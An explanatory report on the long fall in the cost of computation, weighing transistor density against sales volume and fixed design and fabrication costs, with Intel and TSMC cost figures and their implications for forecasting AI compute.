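# Why the cost of computation falls: sales volume, fixed fabrication costs and transistor density, and what this means for forecasts of AI compute

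## What does a computation cost, and how far has that cost fallen?

The cost of computation is the price of having a machine do a given amount of arithmetic. In AI the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). After inflation, the cost of computation has fallen for about eighty years. A dollar bought several hundred billion times as much calculation in 2006 as in the mid-1940s, and Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, knew of no other good or service whose productivity had grown as much.

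People who study the fall in the cost of computation mostly explain it in one of two ways. One is that transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, have shrunk, so more fit on the same piece of silicon. The other is that chip sales have grown enormously, which spreads the very high cost of designing chips and building factories over more chips. Forecasting how much computing AI developers will be able to buy requires deciding how much weight to give each explanation.

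### From design to finished chip

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design a chip by deciding what the circuit should do, describing its logic, and using software to turn that description into a physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction by the think tank IAPS. The layout has to suit one particular process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as 28nm or 5nm. Specialists then use the layout to make photomasks, which work like stencils for light.

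A chip factory, or fab, starts with wafers, which are polished discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Machines coat a wafer with material and a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch away the areas left unprotected. They repeat this with different masks and materials over hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries transistors and the metal wiring between them. Because the machines treat the wafer as a whole, they form trillions of transistors together, and the cost of processing the wafer is spread across everything on it.

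Usually a different plant cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies, tests them and packages the good ones. The share of dies without defects is called the yield. A bad die costs as much to fabricate as a good one, so low yield raises the cost of every chip that works. Packaging once involved little more than putting the die in a protective case with connectors. For an AI chip, it also involves mounting the logic die, which does the arithmetic, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data. The Taiwanese company TSMC calls its version of this advanced packaging CoWoS.

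Different companies do these jobs. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips, and nearly all of them are made by TSMC, a foundry (a company that fabricates chips other firms design). *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, names SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the main makers of HBM, and the Dutch company ASML as the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Each firm's price includes a margin, which adds to the costs of the firm that buys from it.

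### From production cost to cost per operation

A chip's price can be several times its production cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares this cost with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000, which imply a gross margin (the share of the price left after production cost) of about 80%. Memory accounts for $2,900 of the production cost, packaging for $1,100, failed packages for roughly $1,000, and the two logic dies together for only $900.

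That estimate covers only variable cost, which rises with each additional chip. Epoch AI left out research and development, which is a fixed cost because Nvidia pays for a design once, however many chips it sells. One company's variable cost can also cover another's fixed cost. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer of B200 logic dies costs Nvidia about $17,000, which is a variable cost for Nvidia, but part of that money lets TSMC recover the fixed cost of a fab it has already built. *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) puts the cost of a new fab at about $100 million for the old 180nm process and about $10 billion for 5nm.

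A buyer cares about the work a chip does over its life:

> cost per operation = (chip price + lifetime electricity cost) ÷ (peak FLOP/s × average share of peak achieved × seconds in service)

A chip that costs $30,000, has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and averages 40% of that peak over four years of service would perform about 5 × 10²² operations. If it draws 1,000 watts throughout, its power would cost about $3,300, assuming electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and another 14% for cooling and other overheads, as in Epoch AI's 2026 model of a data center. The chip and its power would together cost $33,300, which is roughly 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ dollars per operation, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar.

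Electricity is a small part of this cost, even in estimates that include more kinds of expenses. The inputs to Epoch AI's model of a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment imply that electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, out of a total of $8.5 billion. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that energy made up 2–6% of the cost of developing four large models, including staff.

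The assumed lifetime matters much more. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment in the same data center lasts three years, and drops to $7 billion if it lasts seven. This makes the calculation somewhat circular, because chips lose value mainly when better ones come out, so the cost of computation today depends on how fast that cost is falling. Cottier and colleagues account for this by assuming that a chip loses value at the rate that price-performance (computing performance per dollar) improves, which leaves it worth about 72% of its purchase price after one year. They then count only the value the chips lose during a training run as its hardware cost. They estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run used up only about $40 million of hardware value and energy.

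Chips can become more expensive even as computation becomes cheaper. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but by Epoch AI's figures the H100 delivers seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

### The record since 1850

The longest series comes from Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, who collected prices and speeds for 253 computing devices, with hand calculation as the starting point. To convert a machine's price into an hourly cost, he charged 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer therefore costs ten cents an hour, before operating costs. To compare speeds, he had to link different tests: addition times for the early calculators, formulas based on memory and arithmetic speed for mid-century machines, and suites of real programs for modern ones.

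Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Hardly any of that fall came before the Second World War. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times better than a skilled clerk. The cost series has a statistical break around 1944.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the approach to 2022, using the prices of chips instead of whole computers. It covers ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), from which many AI chips were developed. Both works report logarithmic rates, but in different bases, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The table converts them all into ordinary yearly falls.

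| Series | Period | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, computing devices | before 1945 | under 1% |
| | 1945–1955 | 36% |
| | 1955–1965 | 35% |
| | 1965–1975 | 30% |
| | 1975–1985 | 19% |
| | 1985–1995 | 52% |
| | 1995–2006 | 46% |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2000–2005 | 36% |
| | 2005–2015 | 19% |
| | 2015–2022 | 3% |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 2006–2015 | 28% |
| | 2015–2022 | 17% |

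The cost of computation began to fall two decades before Gordon Moore made the observation behind Moore's law. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) says the law had transistors doubling every 12 months in Moore's 1965 version and every 24 months in his 1975 revision. Computers ran on relays and vacuum tubes in the first years after 1945, so transistor density can't explain the early fall in cost. Performance didn't simply track density later, either. Nordhaus found that computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implied between 1982 and 2001, even using a doubling every 18 months, which is faster than the 1975 version.

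AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reviews four datasets and reports how long computing per dollar takes to grow tenfold. Since the 1940s, tenfold growth has taken about five years measured in instructions per second, and 7.7 years measured in floating-point operations. Over the quarter-century before the review, it took about four years, equivalent to a 44% yearly fall in cost. For the cheapest hardware between 2011 and 2017, it took 10 to 16 years. Performance per dollar has since grown faster for AI chips, by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

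Some of the disagreement comes only from how the growth rates are expressed. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, gave growth of 55% a year since 1940, while the 2007 version gives 45% since 1945. But the 2007 figure is a logarithmic rate, equal to ordinary growth of 57% a year. If the 2001 figure is an ordinary rate, as AI Impacts reads it, the two nearly agree.

Other differences are real and come from the choice of what to measure. One choice is between the price of a whole computer and the price of its processor. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809 and the Intel processor inside it $218, so a price series for computers includes a lot of disk drives, ports and assembly that a series for chips leaves out. The type of machine also matters. Nordhaus calculated that an IBM supercomputer of 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer of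 2004. The task matters too, and the 3% for CPUs after 2015 is an average of four tests that moved in opposite directions. On Coyle and Hampton's figures, the cost of getting many tasks done in parallel fell by around 10% a year, while the cost of speed on a single floating-point task rose by about 15% a year.

Agreement between the older series also deserves some caution, because several of them use the same early data from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The rapid fall in cost after 1945 is beyond doubt, but the rate in any one decade is much less certain. For recent years, the rate depends heavily on whether one measures CPUs or GPUs.

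### Density, volume, and what "volume" means

According to the density explanation, computation gets cheaper because engineers fit more transistors on each wafer. The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a wafer divided by the number of transistors on it. If engineers double the density and the wafer costs less than twice as much to process, each transistor gets cheaper. Smaller transistors also switched faster, and until about 2005, packing them more densely did not raise the power a chip drew per unit of area. On this view, engineering progress determines how fast costs fall, and the number of chips sold has little effect.

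According to the volume explanation, growing demand lowers the cost of computation by spreading fixed costs over more chips. A company has to spend billions on a fab and a design before its first sale, so a chip that sold in small numbers would be very expensive however dense it was. *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, an essay from the 1990s, observes that the price of a chip factory seemed to double every three years, and that the cost per transistor fell anyway "because volumes are so enormous". The same essay counts density among the most important gains in computing. Volume and density can both lower the cost, and the dispute is over how much each contributes and whether density would have kept rising without the sales.

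Higher sales volume can lower the cost of a chip in several ways. The simplest is by spreading fixed costs over more chips. A hypothetical $1 billion bill for design and masks adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip if the company sells 100,000 of them, and $200 if it sells five million, roughly the number of Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) that Epoch AI assumed in its cost estimate. If the next chip sells far fewer units, the cost per chip goes back up.

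Learning, by contrast, depends on everything a manufacturer has made so far, so a bad year for sales slows it but doesn't undo it. Lecture notes from Georgetown University describe how the cost of a process drops as growing expertise brings better methods, better equipment and less waste. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubles.

Revenue from today's chips also pays for the research and fabs behind the next process node. *Experimental Investigation of Programmed State Stability in OxRAM Resistive Memories* (2018) calls this a "virtuous circle": smaller transistors lower the unit cost, the market grows, and the growth brings investment in the next node. This financing makes it hard to separate the effect of sales volume from that of transistor density. If sales pay for denser chips, cost will follow density closely in the data even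 though demand is driving both.

The computing that AI developers can buy equals their spending multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. If density improves regardless of demand, forecasters can predict these two factors separately and multiply them. That method is wrong if cost depends on demand, because a change in spending then also changes how much each dollar buys. For example, if a tenfold rise in spending makes each dollar buy 50% more operations, the computing developers can buy grows fifteenfold instead of tenfold. A slump in investment would leave developers with fewer dollars, and each dollar would buy less than it would have if the earlier trend had continued.

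## How much of the fall comes from packing transistors more densely?

The density explanation goes back to a 1965 article by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. Moore asked how many components, such as transistors, a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimize the cost of each. In a passage that the engineering website EmbeddedRelated reproduces, he explains that the cost per component at first falls almost in proportion to the number of components, because the silicon and the package cost about the same however many they hold. But each extra component can also fail, so a smaller share of chips work, and eventually the ruined chips cost more than the extra components save. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip, and Moore noted that this number was rising quickly while costs fell.

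A toy calculation shows why those two trends go together. Suppose a chip costs the same to make however many components it holds, and each component has a 2% chance of a defect that ruins the whole chip. The cost per working component is then lowest at about 50 components. If better manufacturing halves the chance of a defect to 1%, the lowest cost per working component comes at about 100 components and is half what it was before.

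That calculation does not depend on smaller transistors. Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975, and thought they would fit into about a quarter of a square inch with the precision manufacturers already had. The economist Flamm observes in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021) that Moore did not foresee how quickly manufacturers would learn to print smaller features. Because features shrank, Moore's forecast about component counts also became an explanation of why costs fell.

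### From smaller transistors to cheaper ones

Flamm sets out the link between density and cost in one equation:

> cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × silicon area per transistor

"Good" silicon is the area of the dies that work. The equation is true by definition, but it is useful because it separates changes in the cost of a wafer from changes in the size of a transistor.

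For decades, each new process node reduced the length of the smallest feature a manufacturer could print by about 30%. A feature 0.7 times as long and 0.7 times as wide takes up 0.49 times the area, so density doubled. If processing a square centimetre of silicon still costs the same, each transistor then costs half as much. Until the mid-1990s a new node arrived about every three years, so the cost per transistor would fall 21% a year. Nodes then began to arrive every two years, which raises the rate to 29%. Flamm therefore treats a fall of 20–30% a year as the minimum to expect from shrinking while this pattern lasted.

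The prices of memory chips fell even faster, by about 45% a year between 1974 and 1985. Flamm attributes part of the difference to design. Engineers found ways to fit a memory cell into less space, and they stacked the wiring in layers above the transistors. Both changes raised density without requiring machines that could print finer features. Flash memory makers later relied almost entirely on design. Micron stopped planning for nodes beyond 16nm and stacked its memory cells vertically instead, because this cost less than making them smaller.

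### Why wafers stayed cheap, and why that ended

The 20–30% figure depends on wafer costs staying nearly flat. Between 1983 and 1998, wafer costs per area of silicon rose by about 5.5% a year, more than doubling over the period. But that estimate includes defective dies, and yields improved over the same years, so the cost per area of good silicon rose much more slowly.

Each new node needed more expensive processing, but manufacturers periodically brought the cost per area back down by moving to larger wafers. Fab machines process a whole wafer at once, so many steps cost only a little more on a larger one. A 300mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200mm wafer, so if it costs 1.5 times as much to process, the cost per area falls by a third.

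Foundry prices show the effect. According to IC Insights, a market research firm cited in EEJournal (2018), the price of a processed wafer more than doubled between 130nm, made on 200mm wafers, and 90nm, made on 300mm wafers. The wafer's area also more than doubled, so the price per area hardly changed. Between 28nm and 20nm, the wafer price doubled again but the wafer was no larger, so the price per area doubled too.

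In 2005 Intel expected the industry to move to 450mm wafers at the 22nm node. But Intel began selling 22nm chips in 2012 without changing wafer size, and nobody had introduced 450mm wafers by 2020. Larger wafers require new versions of most of the machines in a fab, and the companies that develop those machines have to recover the expense from their customers. By 2012 Intel was predicting that soon only Samsung, TSMC and Intel would make enough logic chips to justify a leading fab. With so few potential buyers, the new machines were probably too risky an investment. Larger wafers also save less on lithography than on other steps, because lithography machines expose a wafer one small area at a time.

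### What Intel's figures show

In 2015 Intel showed its investors a chart that splits its cost per transistor in the same way as Flamm's equation. Intel kept the dollar amounts secret and set every value at 130nm to 1. Flamm read these numbers off the chart:

| Year | Node | Wafer cost per area | Silicon area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
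| 2004 | 90nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2006 | 65nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2008 | 45nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

By 2014 Intel was packing transistors more than twenty times as densely as in 2002, but each square millimetre of wafer cost 2.5 times as much to process. The cost per transistor therefore fell to about a ninth of its 2002 level, an average fall of 17% a year. Had wafer costs stayed at their 2002 level, the fall would have been about 23% a year. Higher density thus accounts for more than all of the fall in Intel's cost per transistor, because rising wafer costs offset part of its effect.

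There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, area per transistor shrinks by the same 38% at every node from 130nm to 22nm, which Flamm finds puzzling and takes as a sign that Intel drew a trend line instead of averaging real chips. Second, Intel told investors in 2012 that its cost per transistor had fallen by 89% between 90nm and 22nm, a ninefold improvement over eight years, but its 2015 chart shows a fall of 74% between the same nodes, which is only a fourfold improvement. Flamm thinks an important reason for the change is that Intel stopped dividing the area of real chips by their number of transistors, and switched to a theoretical density that leaves out some of the space needed for wiring.

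The annual rate also depends on how long each node takes to arrive. Intel expected its 10nm node to cut the cost of a transistor by 41%. If 10nm processors had come out in 2017, as Intel planned, that cut would have worked out to 21% a year. They came out in 2019, so even if Intel achieved the full saving, it worked out to less than 10% a year. Other manufacturers had delays too. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) finds that transistor density now takes more than three years to double.

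### Did transistors stop getting cheaper at 28nm?

Most chip designers buy wafers from foundries, and wafer prices were falling more slowly even before 28nm. Flamm reproduces a price index for foundry wafers by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, adjusted for quality, which fell by 16% in 2005 but only 8% in 2010. Soon afterwards, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained publicly that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20nm node. They launched graphics processors at 28nm in 2011 and did not move to 14nm and 16nm until 2016.

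Two charts from 2015 appear to conflict on whether new nodes were still making transistors cheaper. The foundry GlobalFoundries showed its cost of making a transistor still falling at the newest nodes. Handel Jones, of the consultancy IBS, showed the cost per logic gate, a small group of transistors that performs one logical step, rising below 28nm. Flamm suggests that both could be right. GlobalFoundries was counting what it spends to process wafers, while Jones probably also included the customer's fixed costs of designing the chip and making its masks, which have grown steeply. A new node could then make transistors cheaper for a company that sells many chips but more expensive for one that sells few.

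Jones's estimate was also very influential. Greg Yeric, an engineer at the chip designer ARM, told an industry conference in 2015 that all the graphs of rising cost came from a single IBS report, which relied on a model because foundries publish so little. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, published an account of the talk. In his slides *Moore's Law*, Yeric (2016) concluded that the cost per transistor was still falling after 28nm, but less straightforwardly than before.

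Evidence on the other side also came from companies that make or buy chips. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had gone up at 14nm and would keep rising. In 2020 the chip designer Marvell showed investors a chart in which the cost of 100 million gates stopped falling after 28nm. *Cost of transistors*, a technical note that reproduces Marvell's numbers, gives a physical reason. At about this point, flat transistors began to leak too much current, so manufacturers had to switch to three-dimensional ones, which take more processing steps to make.

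The argument started again in 2023, when Milind Shah took the same position at another industry conference. Shah was Google's head of chip packaging, according to TechSpot's *Google IT hardware manager says Moore's Law has been dead*. Until 28nm, each generation had cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. Shah said that the decline "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". The quotation comes from Or-Bach, who made the same claim in 2014 and has an interest in it being true, because he runs a company that develops an alternative to shrinking transistors.

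PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* argues that retail prices don't fit Google's claim. In the early 2010s, a top Intel desktop processor had a little over two billion transistors and cost just under $600, or $999 for the extreme edition. Its successor a decade later had about 25 billion and cost $550. PC Gamer argues that the newer processor would cost several thousand dollars if transistors had not become cheaper.

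That doesn't follow, because the silicon can be a small part of the price, as it is for the B200. If the die in the older Intel processor cost $20, one with twelve times as many transistors would cost $240 at the same cost per transistor, and Intel could still sell it for $550. PC Gamer's other point is stronger. The figures behind Shah's claim seem to be mostly TSMC's prices, and TSMC trailed Intel in 2012 but now leads the world. It may therefore charge a higher margin, which could explain part of the apparent stall in cost per transistor.

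Estimates of TSMC's wafer prices from April 2020, published by TechPowerUp, suggest that transistors were still getting cheaper, but slowly. A 5nm wafer cost $16,988, 2.8 times as much as a 10nm wafer at $5,992, while density rose 3.3-fold in the roughly three years between them. The price per transistor therefore fell by about 14%, or 5% a year. Going from 10nm to 5nm took two generations, so the price would have halved if it had still been falling to 0.7 times its previous level with each generation. Whether the price fell by 5% a year after 28nm or not at all, shrinking transistors contributed far less than the 20–30% a year of earlier decades.

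### The newest nodes

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, and the reported prices for 3nm and 2nm wafers differ. TechNode (2025) gives about $30,000 for a 2nm wafer and $25,000 to $27,000 for a 3nm wafer. Overclock3D's *TSMC 2nm yields push past 90% as wafer costs reach $30,000* gives the same price for 2nm but $18,000 for 3nm. PhoneArena reports $22,000 to $24,000 for 2nm.

A 2nm chip would have to be 11–20% denser than a 3nm chip to keep the price per transistor level on TechNode's figures, and about two-thirds denser on Overclock3D's. PhoneArena notes that 2nm would be the first major node to raise the cost per transistor if the price of a wafer went up by 50%.

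The comparison with 5nm is less favourable. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*, a 2nm wafer costs about twice as much as a 5nm wafer, so density would have to double for the cost per transistor to stay level. That is hard to achieve because, as Or-Bach points out, the cells of SRAM, the fast memory built into logic dies, have not shrunk since 5nm.

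Prices have continued to rise since those reports. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) describes a planned increase of up to 15% for 3nm wafers. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers had begun receiving notice of further increases for 2027. Some of the increase comes from a shortage of capacity, so these prices are a poor guide to what a transistor costs to make.

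Two analysts have tried to estimate the production cost itself, and both conclude that it is now rising. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, models a large AI die and finds that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to make at TSMC's 5nm node and about $11 at A16, the node that follows 2nm. Bajarin pieced together the inputs from scattered data, and is more confident of the direction than of the exact numbers. One cause is the cost of fab equipment, which for a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month has risen from roughly $16 billion at 5nm to $28–30 billion at 2nm and A16. Another is yield, a particular problem for AI chips because a large die is more likely to contain a defect.

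Hutcheson (2025), a self-described champion of Moore's Law for four decades, agrees. He argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that the cost of a wafer per unit of area is now rising faster than density, which in Flamm's equation means that the cost per transistor goes up. Neither analyst has published enough to settle the matter, but Bajarin's model would have to contain a large error for the cost per transistor to still be falling at anything like the old rate of 20–30% a year.

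### Faster transistors that used less power

Shrinking transistors used to make them better as well as cheaper. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers reduce all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage together. A transistor 30% shorter switches in 30% less time, so the chip can run about 40% faster. Each transistor also needs half the power, so even with twice as many in the same area, the chip gives off no more heat.

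Zhang estimates that before about 2005, clock speed rose 40% with each generation, and doubling the number of transistors let a processor do about 41% more work per cycle. Together these gains doubled performance, so at an unchanged price per chip, the cost of an operation halved with each generation. About half of that improvement came from clock speed rather than the number of transistors.

Clock speeds stopped rising around 2004. Running chips at ever higher frequencies took disproportionately more power, and denser chips could no longer get rid of the heat without expensive cooling. Intel's desktop processors reached about 4 GHz and stayed there for years. Flamm finds that their scores on standard test programs improved by 58% a year for integer arithmetic and 64% for floating-point arithmetic between 1995 and 2000, but by about 17% and 25% a year from 2005 to 2016.

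Chipmakers used their additional transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. This helps only if programmers can divide the work among the cores. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Calculations on matrices, which make up most of the work in AI, are much easier to divide.

Power then became a limit for chips with many cores too. Transistors still use less power with each generation, but their power use no longer falls as fast as their size, so a denser chip produces more heat per unit of area. Researchers whom Flamm cites projected that by 2018 as much as half of a chip might have to stay switched off at any moment to keep it from overheating. Lower power still gives buyers a reason to pay for a new node when its transistors are no cheaper. Bajarin finds that companies buying AI systems now look at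 how much work the whole installation does per watt and per dollar, and hardly consider the cost of a transistor.

### How much of the record density can explain

We can roughly estimate how much of the long fall in the cost of computation comes from shrinking transistors. Under Zhang's rule, denser and faster transistors together halve the cost of an operation with each node. The cost therefore falls by 21% a year until the mid-1990s, when nodes were three years apart, and by 29% a year after that. Under the more generous assumption that every extra transistor adds its full share of computing capacity, the cost falls by 64% per node, which is 29% a year before the mid-1990s and 40% a year after.

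In Nordhaus's series for whole computers, the cost fell by 19% a year between 1975 and 1985. Shrinking transistors could explain all of that. But the cost then fell by 52% a year until 1995, which is far more than even the generous assumption allows, and by 46% a year from 1995 to 2006, which is also more than it allows. Better processor designs, cheaper disks and lower profit margins could all have contributed to the difference, so it isn't necessarily due to sales volume.

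After 2010 the opposite problem appears, at least for some chips, because prices fell more slowly than reported costs. Intel reported that its cost per transistor fell by 13–22% a year between 2010 and 2014. Flamm collected Intel's list prices for desktop processors and found that, adjusted for speed, memory and other features, they fell by only 3.5% a year over almost the same period. Either Intel's costs were falling more slowly than it told investors, or it was keeping the savings.

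Byrne, Oliner and Sichel used the same price lists but reached a different result, finding that prices fell by about 42% a year between 2009 and 2013. They used only prices from each processor's first year on sale and measured quality only by scores on test programs. Flamm argues that these scores leave out features that affect both a chip's price and the cost of making it, and that the estimate therefore exaggerates the fall. The disagreement matters for the density explanation because buyers benefit from cheaper transistors only if sellers pass the saving on.

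### What determines the cost of a wafer

Flamm's equation divides a fall in cost into its parts, but it doesn't explain why processing an area of silicon stayed so cheap for so long. Larger wafers and better yields are only part of the reason. A large part of a wafer's cost is its share of the cost of the fab, which shrinks as the fab sells more wafers. If a $16 billion fab processes 50,000 wafers a month for five years, its construction adds about $5,300 to the cost of each wafer, or twice that if the fab processes half as many.

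The equation also takes the arrival of each new node as given. In practice, companies had to pay for the research and could influence how quickly nodes arrived. In the early 1990s, American chipmakers drew up a shared roadmap to speed up new technology and compete better with foreign rivals. Afterwards, nodes began to arrive every two years instead of three.

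## How does selling more chips lower the cost of each one?

A fab is only one of a chipmaker's fixed costs. If those costs total F and each chip costs a further v to make, n chips cost F + vn altogether, and dividing by n gives the average:

> unit cost = fixed cost ÷ number of chips + variable cost

Doubling the number of chips halves the fixed cost per chip but doesn't change the variable cost per chip. Each further doubling therefore saves half as much as the one before, and the unit cost can't fall below the variable cost.

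Flamm cites an estimate by the market research firm Gartner that designing an advanced chip for the 16/14nm node cost $270 million in 2014. Suppose, for illustration, that making, packaging and testing each chip then costs another $50.

| Chips sold | Design cost per chip | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2,700 | $2,750 |
| 1 million | $270 | $320 |
| 10 million | $27 | $77 |
| 100 million | $2.70 | $52.70 |

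The chip is the same in every row. Increasing sales from 100,000 to 1 million cuts the unit cost by 88%, while increasing them from 10 million to 100 million cuts it by 32%. Further growth could cut it by at most another 5%.

In their 1997 essay *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Gordon Bell and Jim Gray credited enormous volumes for the falling cost of transistors. In 1975, when Bell was head of research at the computer maker Digital Equipment, he had forecast that a $1 million computer would sell for $8,000 in 1997. He was right about that machine, but he didn't foresee that mass production would lower prices further and let the industry sell 100 million personal computers a year.

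### What chipmakers pay for in advance

A foundry has to develop a new process before it can sell any wafers made with it. In TechInsights' *The R&D Crisis redux*, one analyst estimates that the research needed to reach the first customer design has become almost 30% more expensive with each node. The analyst projects that the future 7A node will cost just under $10 billion to develop if that growth continues, and more than $8 billion even if it slows. TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* record NT$246 billion (roughly $8 billion) of research and development spending in 2025, 21% more than in 2024, but that total covers everything TSMC was developing rather than one node.

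Estimates of design cost are much less reliable. They mostly come from Gartner and IBS, the consultancy whose chart helped start the argument about 28nm. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* compares two sets of IBS estimates, from 2014 and 2018, and Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* adds a later one.

| Node | Gartner | IBS, 2014 | IBS, 2018 or later |
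|---|---|---|---|
| 90nm | under $30 million | – | – |
| 28nm | $170 million | $85 million | $51 million |
| 16/14nm | $270 million | $310 million | $106 million |
| 5nm | – | – | $542 million |
| 2nm | – | – | $725 million |

Between 2014 and 2018, IBS cut its estimate of the cost of designing a 16/14nm chip by two-thirds. Either the first estimate was too high or designing for a node gets much cheaper as engineers gain experience with it. Semiconductor Engineering suggests that a similar reduction would bring the 5nm estimate down to about $280 million. Design & Reuse's *How Much Will That Chip Cost?* also finds that actual costs at 16/14nm were generally much lower than the projections of up to $300 million.

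The finances of start-ups provide a rough check. Innovium, which made networking chips, raised $402 million and still had $145 million when Marvell bought it in 2021. Ignoring any revenue, the whole company had spent about $257 million on three generations of chips, the last at 7nm.

One reason for the gap is that designers reuse blocks of circuitry from earlier chips, license others, and turn one architecture into a family of products, while the headline estimates assume they start from scratch. Another reason is that the estimates include more than circuit design. Of the $725 million for a fairly large 2nm chip, $314 million is for software and $154 million is for verification, which is checking that the design does what it should. Even so, Semiconductor Engineering considers the published numbers the right order of magnitude for the most advanced designs.

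Design costs have also risen fast enough to cancel the savings from a lot of sales growth. According to Gartner's figures, they rose at least ninefold between 2004 and 2014, so a company had to sell at least nine times as many chips to keep the design cost per chip from rising.

AI could reduce this cost, but so far there is better evidence that it changes what companies spend the money on. An executive at the chip-design company Arteris told Semiconductor Engineering that AI tools let engineers explore many more versions of a design. Each version takes computing time, so some of the spending shifts from salaries to computing. Demand for design work is also growing. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* describes design as a major bottleneck because chips are becoming more complex, schedules are getting shorter, and a third of American semiconductor workers are over 55.

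If AI tools halved a $725 million design bill, a company that sells 100,000 chips would save about $3,600 a chip, while one that sells five million would save about $73. Cheaper design would therefore reduce the cost advantage of selling more chips.

Photomasks are a smaller fixed cost. A chip has historically needed 10 to 30 of them, according to Flamm, who treats a set of masks as a fixed cost for products with low or moderate sales. At very high volumes the cost is partly variable, because masks wear out and a company that makes the same chip on many machines needs duplicates. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* finds that the cost of a mask set has risen much faster than the price of a wafer. A hypothetical $20 million set would add $20,000 to the cost of each wafer in an order of 1,000, but only $200 in an order of 100,000.

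These costs determine how many chips a designer has to sell before a newer node pays off. By Gartner's estimates, a 16/14nm design cost $100 million more than a 28nm design. If the newer node made each chip $10 cheaper to manufacture, the designer would have to sell 10 million chips to break even. With the lower IBS estimates from 2018, the difference is $55 million and the break-even point is 5.5 million chips. SemiAnalysis argues that the cost per transistor was still falling at 5nm and 3nm, but only for companies that buy a lot of wafers.

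The largest fixed cost is usually the fab. Under Rock's law, the cost of a leading fab doubles about every four years. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* reports IBS's $28 billion forecast, which matches Bajarin's estimate of $28–30 billion for equipment at 2nm. TSMC's own plans suggest a similar amount. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei announced another $100 billion in Arizona for "four or more" fabs, including some for advanced packaging. That is at most $25 billion per fab.

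The cost of a fab has recently grown more slowly than Rock's law implies. Bajarin's figure for the same monthly capacity at 5nm was $16 billion, so the cost rose by 75–88% in the roughly five years between the two nodes. Doubling every four years would have raised it by 138%. Governments also pay part of the cost. TSMC received NT$76 billion in grants in 2025, mostly towards plants abroad, equal to 6% of its spending on property, plant and equipment.

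### Filling a fab

A company spreads the price of a fab over the years it expects to use the fab, and records each year's share as a cost called depreciation. TSMC depreciates its machinery in equal amounts over five years and its buildings over 10 to 20.

An illustrative fab costs $7 billion and can process 50,000 wafers a month, or three million over five years. If its owner writes off the full price in that time, the fab adds about $2,300 to the cost of each wafer at full capacity. The table shows how that amount rises when the fab runs below capacity, and repeats the calculation for a $28 billion fab of the same capacity.

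| Share of capacity in use | Cost per wafer, $7 billion fab | Cost per wafer, $28 billion fab |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,300 | $9,300 |
| 75% | $3,100 | $12,400 |
| 50% | $4,700 | $18,700 |
| 25% | $9,300 | $37,300 |

At the reported price of about $30,000 for a 2nm wafer, the owner of the more expensive fab would lose money running it at a quarter of capacity, even if materials, power and staff were free.

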